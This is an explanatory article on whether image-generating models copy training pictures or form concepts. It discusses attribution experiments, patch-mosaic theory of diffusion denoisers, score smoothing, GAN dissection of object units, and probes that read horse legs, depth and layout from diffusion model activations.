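Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT tested whether removing training pictures changed a model's output. Retraining a model once for every picture would take far too long, so they built "diffusion ensembles", as MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) explains. These generators are made of many small networks, each trained on a different slice of the data. Switching off every network trained on a certain picture gives the generator that would have existed without that picture. The resulting images were about as good, by standard measures, as those of 24 conventional diffusion models trained on the same data.

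Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. For each generated image, they compared the versions that the ensemble produced with different parts of the training data removed, and measured how far the most different version was from the original. This distance shrank as an inverse power of training set size, whether they measured it in pixels or by meaning, an effect they called attribution decay. The effect also appeared in a small-scale test with 1,282 separately trained models, and when they kept the removed share of the data constant.

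With large enough training sets, researchers could often remove every image by one artist without changing a given output. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows an output from a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists, beside the versions produced when each artist was left out in turn. A Polish news report, Spider's Web's *AI tworzy obraz nie wiadomo z czego. Jest problem*, adds that single examples mattered much more in small sets, and that the study does not show that models never memorise.

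The removals don't quite support Gifford's conclusion that the models create new images rather than copy what they receive. If a training set contains two identical photographs, deleting either one changes little, even if the output depends entirely on the pair. Similarly, if 1,000 photographs contain almost the same square of bay-coloured fur, a patch-matching program gives each square about a thousandth of the weight, so losing one hardly matters. Two sets of 100,000 faces must also contain many nearly identical small patches, so two patch-matching programs, one using each set, could draw similar faces from the same noise. Both experiments are strong evidence against copying whole photographs but weak evidence against stitching patches together.

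### Mosaics of training patches

Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way. This destroyed no information, since it could be reversed, but it separated pixels that had been neighbours. Denoisers trained on the scrambled faces performed much worse, a hint that local neighbourhoods matter.

Kamb and Ganguli turned this dependence on neighbourhoods into an exact theory by deriving the best possible denoiser under two constraints that convolutional networks impose. The first is locality, which means that the estimate for a pixel can depend only on the *P* by *P* pixels around it. The second is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

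A denoiser with equivariance alone can produce only shifted copies of its training pictures. With locality alone, it compares each window with the patches at the same position in the training photographs, so the head of a generated horse can come from one photograph and its hooves from another. With both constraints, the patches can come from any position. Apart from a rescaling of the pictures, the estimate for pixel *i* is then

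x̂ᵢ = Σₚ wₚ cₚ, where wₚ is proportional to exp(−‖windowᵢ(x_σ) − p‖² / 2σ²)

Here *p* runs over all the patches in the training set, and cₚ is the colour of a patch's central pixel. The formula has the same form as the one for copying, but it compares patches instead of whole photographs, separately for each pixel. Distant pixels can therefore take their colours from different photographs.

The edges of a picture restore some information about position. Most convolutional networks surround the picture with zeros, and a window that contains some of them shows how far it is from the edge. Kamb and Ganguli allow for this by matching corner windows only with corner patches and edge windows only with edge patches.

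They proved that if the generation process converges, every pixel ends up with the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic. Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and a window of 3 by 3 pixels. Each pixel in a finished picture must then be black or white and match the majority of the nine pixels in its window.

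This rule allows a vertical black stripe two pixels wide on a white background. Each pixel in the stripe has six black pixels in its window, and each white pixel beside the stripe has six white ones. A stripe one pixel wide breaks the rule, because each black pixel's window would contain only three black pixels out of nine. Neither training picture contains a stripe, or even an edge, yet the generator can produce leg-like bands. The rule allows three or five stripes as well as one, provided the gaps between them are at least two pixels wide.

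### How well the theory predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula's output with pictures from trained networks, starting both from the same noise. They first chose the window size that best matched each network at each stage of generation. The windows began large and shrank to 3 by 3 pixels in the last steps. Apart from this calibration, the formula needs no training.

Each row of the table gives their median r², the squared correlation between predicted and generated pixel values, over 100 pictures. A ResNet is a plain stack of convolutional layers. Its window here was at most 17 by 17 pixels.

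| Training pictures | Network | Patch theory | Pure copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothing | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Faces | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The agreement is impressive because the theory predicts particular pictures, most of them unlike any training example. It shows that a network can generate new images in much the way a patch-matcher would. Still, large areas of light and dark account for most of the correlation, so a prediction can score well while missing something a few pixels wide, such as a distant horse's leg. The pictures were tiny, and the networks trained on clothing and on animals and vehicles also received class labels.

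The formula fitted the U-Net's faces best when it matched each window only with patches from the same position. The U-Net's window can cover the whole picture, so the network can detect where each pixel is, and eyes and mouths appear in much the same places throughout the face collection. A horse generator could use position in the same way to put hoof-like patches near the bottom of the frame without having learned what they belong to.

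The patch theory fits less well when a network has attention layers, which break its locality assumption by letting every region of a picture exchange information with every other region. Kamb and Ganguli tested a publicly available network of this type without recalibrating the window sizes, and r² fell to 0.77. Some of its pictures were as incoherent as the formula's, and some were coherent but looked little like the prediction. In the largest group, the network seemed to cut a coherent object out of the predicted mosaic, often smoothing the background and sharpening the object. The patch theory doesn't explain how it did this. Many practical generators have attention layers, so the theory omits the part of their behavior that matters most for explaining legs.

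### A cause of surplus limbs

The theory best explains a familiar kind of mistake. The networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms, and shoes with two toes. Kamb and Ganguli's formula produced the same mistakes when given the same noise.

They attribute the extra trouser legs to the shrinking window, which is less than about five pixels wide in the late steps of generation. Faint vertical bands on the left, in the middle and on the right of the picture can then each sharpen into a trouser leg, because no part of the calculation has access to all three. Every small patch of the result looks like part of a proper pair of trousers. As with the black and white stripes, the local rule determines what a band looks like but not how many bands there are.

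Patch-matching explains why a generator can draw a realistic leg but get the number of legs wrong. It has been shown to cause such errors only in small convolutional networks, and errors in larger generators may have other causes too. An extra leg also does not prove that a network lacks a representation of legs, since the network might have one but fail to coordinate several legs in the same image.

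### Disagreements about locality

Researchers disagree about where the locality comes from. Kamb and Ganguli attribute it to the design of the network, while Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, present evidence that it comes from the images. Nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated and distant ones usually are not, so relying on nearby pixels works well for a denoiser of any design. On that view, a generator with attention would use information from the whole animal only if doing so improved its denoising.

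In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces, varying the number of pooling layers, which shrink the picture inside the network and so widen its window. With four pooling layers, the network mostly copied its training photographs. With the usual three, it drew fairly realistic new faces, and with two, badly distorted ones. Reducing the number of channels made the faces blurry even though the window stayed the same size.

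The blurry faces show that window size alone does not determine the output. This does not necessarily count against Kamb and Ganguli's formula, which describes the best possible denoiser with a given window, because a network with few channels may fall short of it. A more direct problem is that Levine and Weiss also built a patch-based denoiser with a shrinking window, using polynomials instead of a neural network, and it did not produce good new faces.

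*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) showed that several of the patch formulas are versions of one general formula, which compares parts of the noisy picture with parts of the training pictures and averages the matches. The researchers replaced the sharp-edged windows with graded ones and adjusted these to imitate a trained network. This reduced the error, most of all at intermediate noise levels, where the older formulas were least accurate. Limbs may well take shape at those levels, after the broad layout and before the fine texture. But the new formula has many weights tuned to copy a network's output, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the network works by matching patches than the accuracy of a formula with a single adjustable window size.

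### Google's result on smoothing

*Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026), which Google published in July, instead attributes new images to smoothing of the score, the pull towards more probable pictures. This explanation doesn't require patches, so it could also apply to networks that use the whole picture.

Chen's basic example has two training points, −1 and +1, on a line. The exact score at position *x* is

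(tanh(x/σ²) − x) / σ²

With training examples at −1 and +1, the ideal score function pulls every point left of zero towards −1 and every point right of zero towards +1. The switch gets much steeper as the noise falls, with a slope at zero of 12 when σ = 0.5 and 600 when σ = 0.2. Neural networks have trouble learning a slope this steep, especially when training penalises large weights, and learn a gentler one instead. Points near the middle then move slowly and stop between the two training examples.

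Realistic pictures occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations. Chen argues that smoothing hardly affects the pull towards this surface but weakens the pull along it towards individual training pictures. Image generation therefore ends at new points on the surface.

For legs, the question is whether the network has captured the shape of that surface. Two photographs of a horse might differ only in that one foreleg points forwards in the first and backwards in the second. Averaging their pixels would show that leg twice, faintly, whereas a path along the surface would pass through a picture of the horse with the leg upright. Chen's *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (2026) deals mainly with training data spread evenly along a straight line, and extends the result to some simple curved surfaces. Pictures of a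 moving leg form a much more complicated surface. The mathematics helps explain why generators don't just copy, but it doesn't show whether they represent legs.

### Telling a mosaic from a concept

Patch-mixing does better on recombination than on the other three tests. It can join a white lower leg to a dark horse if the training patches fit across the join, and equivariance lets it place the leg somewhere new. It has no way to set the number of legs to three or five, because nothing in the calculation represents that number.

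Patch-matching does poorly at explaining general concepts. Its formula treats patches as similar only when their pixels match, so a black leg and a white leg count as very different, as do black fur and white fur. A learner that groups patches by their surroundings would put the two legs together. A unit that responds to legs of many colours and poses would therefore be hard to explain as patch-matching.

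Whether a patch-matcher can tell a brown leg from a brown fence post depends on the size of its window. The two can look identical in a five-pixel window, while a large window may include the body above the leg. A patch-matcher should start to confuse them when the context that distinguishes them lies outside its window, and a network that still tells them apart must be using something more. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found suggestive examples in their ImageNet denoiser, which learned without labels. One of its channels responded most to dog faces and another to pictures with left-right symmetry, which can't be detected from a small patch. These responses alone don't show that the network uses them to generate images.

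The test of use separates the two explanations most sharply. A patch-matcher has no leg representation to switch off, so its legs would disappear only if someone deleted the patches that contain them, and that would probably remove patches of brown fence post too. If setting a few units to zero removes black, white, straight and bent legs but leaves the fence posts, patch-matching is a poor explanation.

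Researchers can also test whether the network coordinates distant parts of an image. They could stop generation halfway, erase one emerging leg and compare the network's next estimate with the one it would otherwise have made. Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts no immediate change outside the windows that overlap the erased area. A change in the other legs, such as a shift of posture to keep the horse standing, would mean that the network relates the legs to one another. Researchers could also run the formula and the network from the same noise. If the formula produces five legs where the network produces four, they could look for a concept in whatever the network does differently.

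## Units for objects and parts inside GANs

If a generator represents trees or legs separately from everything else, a researcher should be able to find the units responsible and switch them off. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *GAN Dissection*, which they describe as the first systematic analysis of the representations inside GANs. They first looked for units whose activity coincides with a kind of object, then changed those units to see whether the object changed too.

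GANs are no longer the leading image generators. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), diffusion models were more stable to train and soon surpassed them in quality and diversity. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes today's leading generators as a mix of diffusion models and their relatives, models that predict a picture token by token, and hybrids in which a token-based model plans the picture and a diffusion model draws it. GANs are still used mainly where speed or fine control matters. The results below concern this older kind of generator, but most of the GANs studied learned from pictures alone, so they are a good test of learning without labels.

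### Matching units with objects

Any layer of a GAN's generator contains all the information that the later layers need to draw the picture. In a generator that draws churches, a middle layer must therefore contain information about the trees in some form. Bau and colleagues asked whether that information is concentrated in particular units, so that the trees depend almost entirely on them.

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, each trained to draw one type of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms or the outsides of churches. They generated 1,000 pictures and passed them to a segmenter, a separate network trained on labelled photographs to mark which pixels belong to which kind of thing. The segmenter could mark 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. The researchers also divided each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, and counted these as parts.

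A unit's activation map in a middle layer is much coarser than the picture, with as few as 8 by 8 cells, so the program enlarges it to the picture's size. It then turns the map into a mask by keeping only the pixels where the activation exceeds a threshold. Bau and colleagues used separate pictures to choose the threshold that made the unit's mask most informative about the object's mask.

The last step is to calculate the IoU. For example, if a unit's mask covers 400 pixels, a leg mask covers 300, and they share 200, the IoU is 200/500 = 0.4. Each published score is the total shared area divided by the total combined area over the whole sample, so a unit scores lower if it is active in pictures without legs. Each unit is then named after the concept it matches best.

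Bau and colleagues set a fairly low threshold for a match, counting a unit if its IoU was above 0.05 and its mask agreed with the segmenter's on more than 75% of pixels. Two masks of equal size share just under a tenth of their area at an IoU of 0.05, and about half at 0.34.

### Tables, stool legs and heads

A unit in the dining-room generator reached 0.34 for tables. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewing angle and clutter, and Bau and colleagues saw nothing else they obviously had in common. This is good evidence of generality, and patch-matching can't easily explain it. But the generator also represented tables with other units, since 31 of the 512 units in that layer matched tables or parts of tables. Similarly, a layer of the living-room generator had 65 units for sofas.

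The kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and the conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. Nobody had labeled these things in the training photographs. Stool legs are an easier case than horse legs, since they are rigid and always at the bottom of the stool. A unit for the lower half of a stool would also cover nearly the same pixels as a unit for its legs.

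Units in different layers matched different kinds of content. In a living-room generator with 14 internal layers, almost no units in the first layer matched objects, apart from two that favoured the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and parts, while those from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. If animal generators follow the same order, units for legs would appear in earlier layers than units for fur.

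More units matched objects as training went on, and the matches became closer. When the discriminator also received statistics about whole batches of pictures, the generator's pictures became more realistic and its units matched over 40% more kinds of object, part and material. This suggests that the matches come from training the generator to make convincing pictures, not just from the network's design.

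In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on a GAN that generates kitchen images. In the layer with the most matches, 41 units matched parts, 19 matched whole objects, six matched colours and one matched a material. The other 445 units matched nothing on the list. By contrast, the final layer of a network trained to classify scenes had matches for more kinds of object (51) than kinds of part (22). Drawing an oven may depend more on handling its parts separately than recognising a kitchen does. The list of parts again included halves of objects, so some of the 41 units may not correspond to parts that people have names for.

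The follow-up counted any IoU above 0.04. This lower threshold was not necessarily more lenient, because the masks were smaller, covering only the 1% of positions where a unit was most active. With masks of that size, if an object covers 10% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.1, and an unrelated unit has an IoU of about 0.01.

One of the kitchen units matched windows. A threshold on its activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy (guessing would give 50%) whether a picture would contain a large window. But large windows often appeared when the unit was inactive, so other units can probably produce them too.

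### Switching units off

A unit might coincide with trees without helping to draw them. To find out, Bau and colleagues used two interventions. In ablation, they set a group of units to zero and let the later layers finish the picture. In insertion, they set the units to a fixed high value, based on their average activation where the object normally appears. The average causal effect of a group of units U on an object c is the difference between the two results:

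ACE = E[s_c(picture with U inserted)] − E[s_c(picture with U ablated)]

Here s_c is 1 for a pixel that the segmenter marks as c and 0 for any other pixel, and E is the average over pictures and positions. Dividing by the object's usual share of the pixels makes rare and common objects comparable. For example, if trees cover 30% of the tested pixels after insertion, 5% after ablation and 20% normally, the effect is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.20 = 1.25. The effect would be close to zero for units that are active where trees appear but don't help produce them.

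Most objects depend on several units, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test individually. So the program gave each unit an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, which set how far the intervention changed it. It tuned all the strengths together to increase the causal effect while penalizing large values, then chose the 20 units with the highest strengths.

Switching off tree units in the church generator removed trees, though often incompletely, and left the buildings in place. In the 2020 follow-up, ablating the 20 units that best matched trees removed an average of 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. Walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues think the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the building, but the later layers may instead have filled the gap with a plausible wall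 only after the tree units were off. In either case, a few units affected trees in many different pictures while leaving their surroundings in place, which patch-matching does not predict.

In conference rooms, switching off 20 units at a time removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is harder to remove when it is a fixed feature of the scene, as chairs are in a conference room. Redundancy could also explain the difference. A layer in the living-room generator had 65 units for sofas, so switching off 20 would leave 45. Both explanations may be right, since training could produce more units for objects that appear in nearly every picture.

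The researchers picked out 20 units that tended to be active where pictures had visible defects, and ablating them made the pictures more realistic. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units as a control left it at 43.17, so removing 20 units does not by itself change the pictures much.

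### Doors on walls, trees and sky

To insert doors, Bau and colleagues activated 20 door units at a single position in a middle layer of the church generator. Although the activations were the same every time, each door had a size, angle, material and style that suited its building. Doors appeared readily on walls, especially where there was already a window, and almost never on trees or in the sky.

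In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) then followed the change through the network. The change grew until layer 12, and its effect on the last internal layer was larger near buildings than near trees and sky. The later layers must therefore suppress doors in unsuitable places, but the researchers could not explain how.

A model that only matched patches of its training images would also fail to draw a door in the sky, because no training patch shows a door surrounded by sky. So although this failure resembles knowledge of where doors belong, the ablations are stronger evidence that the generator represents objects.

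The missing doors also show that the generator is limited in how it can recombine what it has learned. A door in the sky is a strange idea but not a category mistake, so Evans's constraint would require anything that has both concepts to be able to form it. The church generator can draw both, but its door units produce a door only in surroundings like those in its training pictures. It does recombine to some extent, since the same units produced suitable doors on many buildings that had none in that place.

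### Who supplies the concepts

The segmenter's list limits what dissection can find. A unit that responds to something missing from the list gets no label, or the label of something that overlaps with it. The segmenter also makes many mistakes. Its average IoU on labelled photographs was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. When an older bedroom generator produced distorted pictures, the segmenter labelled parts of them as sky, ground and buildings.

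Bau and colleagues therefore compared dissection's labels with people's. For each of 512 units in the living-room generator, five to nine people looked at the pictures that activated it most and described the highlighted areas in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the people used the same word. Dissection found a match for 154 of these, and other people judged 149 of those labels accurate. It missed the other 47, including a unit for the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures. The labels are mostly reliable where they exist, but people did not agree on a description for 311 of the 512 units.

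Other researchers found similar groupings without a segmenter. In *Editing in Style*, Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) studied StyleGAN, a later type of GAN. They listed the activations of all units at each position in a layer, then used a standard clustering program to group positions with similar lists. The clusters covered eyes, noses and mouths in a face generator, and beds, pillows and windows in a bedroom generator. People still chose the layer and the number of clusters by looking at the results. *Segmentation in Style* (2021) reports that clusters from later layers of StyleGAN2 are finer but less meaningful than those from earlier layers.

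Collins and colleagues also used the clusters to edit generated pictures by copying the style of one part from another picture. Changes to eyes and mouths stayed largely within those areas, but changing a nose slightly altered the rest of the face.

Another way to avoid a fixed list is to let people describe units in their own words. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three people described each of 8,736 units from two versions of BigGAN, a generator that learns with class labels. One of the units responded to noses. In the version trained on ImageNet, adjectives rose from 7.8% of the words in descriptions of first-layer units to 22.8% for the last layer, which fits the shift from objects to surfaces in the dissected GANs. The three descriptions of a unit often differed, with an average similarity of about 0.25, where identical descriptions score 1. The study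 also includes a unit that people described as "the legs of animals", but it belongs to a recognition network trained on labelled photographs.

### Units that change meaning

People also helped the dissected GANs by restricting each one's training images to a single type of scene. A generator trained only on kitchens never has to distinguish stool legs from tree trunks or horses' legs, so a unit that matches stool legs well in kitchens could respond to something else in other scenes.

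Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs*, trained a GAN on 1.8 million photographs of 365 types of scene without scene labels. A clustering program sorted the photographs into 100 groups according to the discriminator's activations, and re-sorted them as training progressed. The generator received a group number along with its random input and learned to produce pictures like those in the group. It had about as many interpretable units as a GAN trained with the true scene labels. Units for recognisable things can therefore form without people first sorting the photographs by scene.

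However, many of those units did not have a fixed meaning. When Liu and colleagues dissected the generator separately for 20 of the groups, 663 of the 1,024 units in one layer changed meaning from one group to another, compared with 562 in the GAN trained with labels. Some units that drew people in one group drew trees in another, although units for water and sky tended to keep their meaning. Some of the changes may be minor, because a unit that barely passes the cut-off of 0.04 can get a new label when different objects are common. But a switch from people to trees is a serious failure of separability for a single unit.

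The generator as a whole might still separate people from trees, because it also receives the group number and could use it to interpret the unit. It might also represent each concept as a pattern across many units. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two reasons why one unit can respond to unrelated concepts. The network may represent concepts along directions that do not line up with its units, or it may represent more concepts than it has units. Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether neurons or directions are better to study. The safest conclusions from dissection are therefore local, such as that these 20 units help to draw trees in this generator's pictures of churches.

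### Legs in a horse generator

The closest evidence about animal legs comes from Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn (2021), in *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation*. They started with a StyleGAN2 that had learned to generate horses without any part labels. For each pixel of a generated horse, they collected the activations at that position from nearly all the layers. They marked the parts of ten generated horses by hand and trained a small network to predict each pixel's part from its activations.

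That network then labelled 5,000 more generated horses, which served as training examples for an ordinary segmentation network. Tritrong and colleagues tested this last network on real photographs, and compared it with an earlier network that had learned directly from marked photographs:

| Part of the horse | IoU using the GAN and ten marked pictures | IoU of the supervised network |
|---|---|---|
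| Head | 0.501 | 0.550 |
| Legs | 0.496 | 0.468 |
| Tail | 0.199 | 0.372 |

Ten pictures show only a small fraction of the poses and colours that horses' legs can have, so the result for legs suggests that the GAN's activations already grouped different-looking legs together. One marked picture was not enough for horses, and the network often treated the rider as part of the horse. For faces, one marked picture worked much better, even when a simple weighted sum of activations replaced the network.

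This is evidence of generality and separability for legs as a pattern across many units, even if no single unit represents legs. It is weaker than the tree experiments in one respect, because Tritrong and colleagues read the activations without changing them. Without a baseline such as the activations of an untrained network, the scores also do not show how much of the grouping came from the GAN's training.

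## Reading legs and scene layout from diffusion models

The small network that Tritrong and colleagues trained on a GAN's activations was a probe, and any result that depends on a probe may partly reflect what the probe learned by itself. Some studies of diffusion models address this problem by comparing trained networks with untrained ones, or by not using a probe.

### How a probe can learn the concept itself

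To train a probe for legs, a researcher passes photographs through the finished generator and records its activations. The program enlarges the coarser activation maps to the size of the picture, so that every pixel has its own list of activations, *h*. A linear probe then calculates a score for each class *k*:

score_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here w_k is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b_k is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe assigns each pixel the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights and constants to match a person's labels for the pixels, and leaves the generator unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new pictures.

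Probes need to be tested on new pictures because, with 8,000 activations per pixel, a linear probe can usually fit any labels for 8,000 pixels, even random ones. But success on new pictures doesn't prove that the generator has the concept of a leg. The activations preserve much of the picture's colour and outline, and an ordinary segmentation network can learn to find legs from these if it gets enough labelled examples. A powerful probe might do the same, in which case the concept would be in the probe and not in the generator.

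One control is to train the same probe on a network with the same design but random weights. An untrained network still passes on a scrambled version of the picture, so this score shows how much the probe can learn from that alone. The control is fairly easy to beat, since scrambled activations may be harder to use than the original pixels.

Another control keeps the trained network but changes the labels. This "control task", first used on language models, assigns arbitrary but consistent labels, so "horse" might always belong to class 3 and "lifted" to class 1. For pictures, a researcher could sort small patches into a few hundred types by colour and texture, then assign each type to a class at random. If a probe scored 0.60 on legs and 0.55 on the arbitrary classes, it could plausibly have learned to identify legs by itself. Scores of 0.60 and 0.10 would be better evidence that the probe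 relied mostly on a representation of legs already in the generator.

The researcher also has to choose the size of the probe. A linear probe can do little more than add up values already in the model, so its success shows that the information is in a simple form, but its failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models: What Do They Know?*, used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, to estimate which way the surface at each pixel faces. With 4,000 labelled pictures, a linear probe was wrong by 28.5 degrees on average. Small adjustments to the generator's layers reduced the error to 20.3 degrees, probably because the information is spread over many layers and the linear probe used one layer at a time.

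### Twenty-one parts of a horse picture

The most direct evidence about legs comes from *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models* (Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used a diffusion model trained on photographs of horses, without captions or part labels. A professional annotator then labeled the parts of 60 photographs using 21 classes, which included leg, hoof, thigh, mane, tail, saddle and rider. The researchers trained their probe on 30 of these photographs and tested it on the other 30.

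To get activations for a real photograph, the researchers added noise to it at three fairly low levels and passed each noisy version through the denoiser. They collected activations from five of the 18 blocks in the network's decoder, which gave 8,448 activations per pixel. The probe was a set of ten small networks that classified each pixel by majority vote.

The probe's mean IoU was 65.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. This is the average over the 21 classes, so it isn't the score for legs, and regions such as the background may well have raised it. The researchers also tested other networks that had learned from the same photographs:

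| Network and method | How the network learned | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Removing noise | 65.0 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 63.4 |
| SwAV | Matching altered copies of the same photograph | 54.0 |
| DatasetGAN, which uses a GAN to make labelled training pictures | Fooling a discriminator | 45.4 |
| GAN, with inputs chosen to recreate each photograph | Fooling a discriminator | 17.7 |

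The diffusion model and the masked autoencoder (MAE), which both learned by restoring missing parts of pictures, did best. This fits the idea that predicting pixels helps a network learn to represent parts. SwAV may do worse because its training encourages it to ignore details that differ between copies of a photograph, and some of those details help to separate small parts.

The 20-point gap between the diffusion model and DatasetGAN overstates how much their representations differ. DatasetGAN learned from labelled pictures that the GAN generated, some of them distorted, while the diffusion probe learned from real photographs. When Baranchuk and colleagues trained the diffusion probe on the GAN's pictures instead, it scored 60.0, so the type of picture accounts for about five of the 20 points. The score of 17.7 is even less informative about GANs, because the search for suitable inputs often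 failed to recreate the horse in the photograph.

The result is more impressive than a similar score for whole horses would be, because the same coat covers the neck, back, shoulder and thigh, so a probe can't tell them apart by the texture of the fur. The probe also has to separate the leg from the thigh above it and the hoof below. The activations must therefore contain information about where each patch belongs on the body.

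The generator, rather than the probe, had probably done much of the grouping. The original probe still scored 56.9 when trained on only ten labelled horse photographs, which are very few from which to learn 21 classes from scratch. On bedrooms and faces, making the probe twice as wide or twice as deep changed the scores by no more than 0.2 points. However, each of the ten small networks has about 1.1 million weights, which is a lot for a probe, and Baranchuk and colleagues did not test an untrained network or a control task on the horses.

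The researchers found further evidence without using labels, by grouping the activations for photographs of faces with a standard clustering program. Some of the clusters covered recognisable parts of the face, and the clusters were most meaningful in the middle blocks of the decoder. Large parts of horses were detectable at higher noise levels than small parts, as one would expect if the denoiser forms the overall layout of a picture before its details.

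The choice of activations can matter as much as the choice of generator. In *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features*, Meng, Xu and colleagues (2024) repeated the horse test on two versions of Stable Diffusion. The larger version, SDXL, scored 53.0 with activations from the places earlier studies had used, but 62.7 with activations from inside its attention layers. Some additional techniques raised this to 66.3. A low score may therefore only mean that the researcher used the wrong activations.

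Stable Diffusion learned from a huge variety of captioned pictures, so it formed such groupings without anyone first picking out the pictures of horses. The captions may have helped, but the comparison with the horse-only model doesn't show how much, because the two models also differ in other ways.

### Finding and moving objects

A successful probe doesn't show whether the generator uses the information. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested this for two simpler properties: where the main object is and how far each part of the scene is from the viewer. They studied an early version of Stable Diffusion trained on captioned pictures without depth measurements.

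The researchers generated 1,000 pictures and discarded those that were distorted, offensive or otherwise unsuitable, which left 617. Other networks marked the main object in each picture and estimated its depth. The researchers then trained a separate linear probe for each attention layer at each of the 15 steps of generation, using 246 of the pictures for training and the other 371 for testing.

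They measured the overlap between the predicted object and the marked one with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of the first mask + area of the second mask)

Like IoU, the Dice coefficient runs from 0 to 1, but it gives partial matches higher scores. Two masks of 400 and 300 pixels that share 200 have an IoU of 0.40 but a Dice coefficient of 400/700 = 0.57. For a single pair of masks, a Dice coefficient of 0.85 corresponds to an IoU of 0.74.

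At the last step, the probes reached an average Dice coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.30 for the best probe on an untrained network. The typical depth error was 0.47 with the trained network and at least 0.95 with the untrained one. Since the probes were linear and the objects ranged from people to furniture, the probes probably had not simply learned what various objects look like. The predicted masks included people's limbs and the legs of chairs, but only as parts of the main object, so they are not evidence that the network represents legs separately.

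Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a separate network turns the result into pixels. As a stricter comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained probes on that second network to test whether the object was already easy to detect in the compressed picture. These probes scored 0.15 at the fifth step, against 0.84 for probes on the denoiser, and 0.71 at the last step, against 0.85. Much of the information can therefore be read from the picture itself by the end, but early on far more of it can be read from the denoiser than from the noisy picture.

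The denoiser determines the position of an object well before the object is visible in the picture. The outline of the object could be detected in the denoiser by the second of the 15 steps, when a person would see little but noise in the picture and a specialised network for finding objects also failed. In one picture of a hotel room, the layout could be read from the activations at the fifth step, but a specialised depth network could not read it from the picture until the eleventh.

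To test whether the generator uses this information, Chen and colleagues tried to move the objects. They shifted each object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, then changed the activations during the first five steps so that the probe would predict the shifted mask. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. They did this with five different shifts for each of the 371 test pictures.

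The median Dice coefficient between the objects in the new pictures and the shifted masks was 0.69. Without the change to the activations, it was 0.46, because a large object still covers part of its shifted mask. Applying the same method to depth reduced the typical error from 1.02 to 0.63. The comparison does not include random changes of the same size, but those would be unlikely to move an object to the place the researchers chose. These results are good evidence that the generator uses these activations to position objects.

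In a few pictures, the researchers also copied an object's depth pattern to another place. A second object appeared there, and it moved further into the background when they increased its depth. Adding a fifth leg to a horse would require a similar intervention on part of an object instead of a whole one.

### Depth, colour and light

Du and colleagues looked for four properties that together determine much of how a scene looks: depth, the direction each surface faces, the colour of the surface without any lighting (albedo), and the effect of the light (shading). Albedo matters for fur because a chestnut flank looks almost black in deep shade. A generator that separates the colour of the coat from the light can represent the lit and shaded parts of the flank as the same colour.

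The researchers did not attach a probe. They added a small correction to some of the generator's weights and trained only that, so the generator produced a map of depth or shading in place of a photograph. For a layer that multiplies its input *a* by a grid of weights *W*, the new output was

o = Wa + W_u W_l a

The two added grids, W_u and W_l, are long and thin, so they contain few numbers. The smallest correction that worked well increased the number of weights in Stable Diffusion by only 0.04%, and 250 labelled pictures were enough for recognisable results. The method also worked on GANs and on a model that generates pictures from coded patches, although it failed on one GAN that produced poor pictures.

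Although this method changes the generator and might have taught it something new, most of the necessary information was probably there already. The same training failed on a version of the network with random weights, and better generators produced more accurate maps. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the generators use this information to draw pictures. The information also isn't unique to generators, since DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled pictures without generating any, gave similar results.

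### Segmentation with the wrong labels, or none

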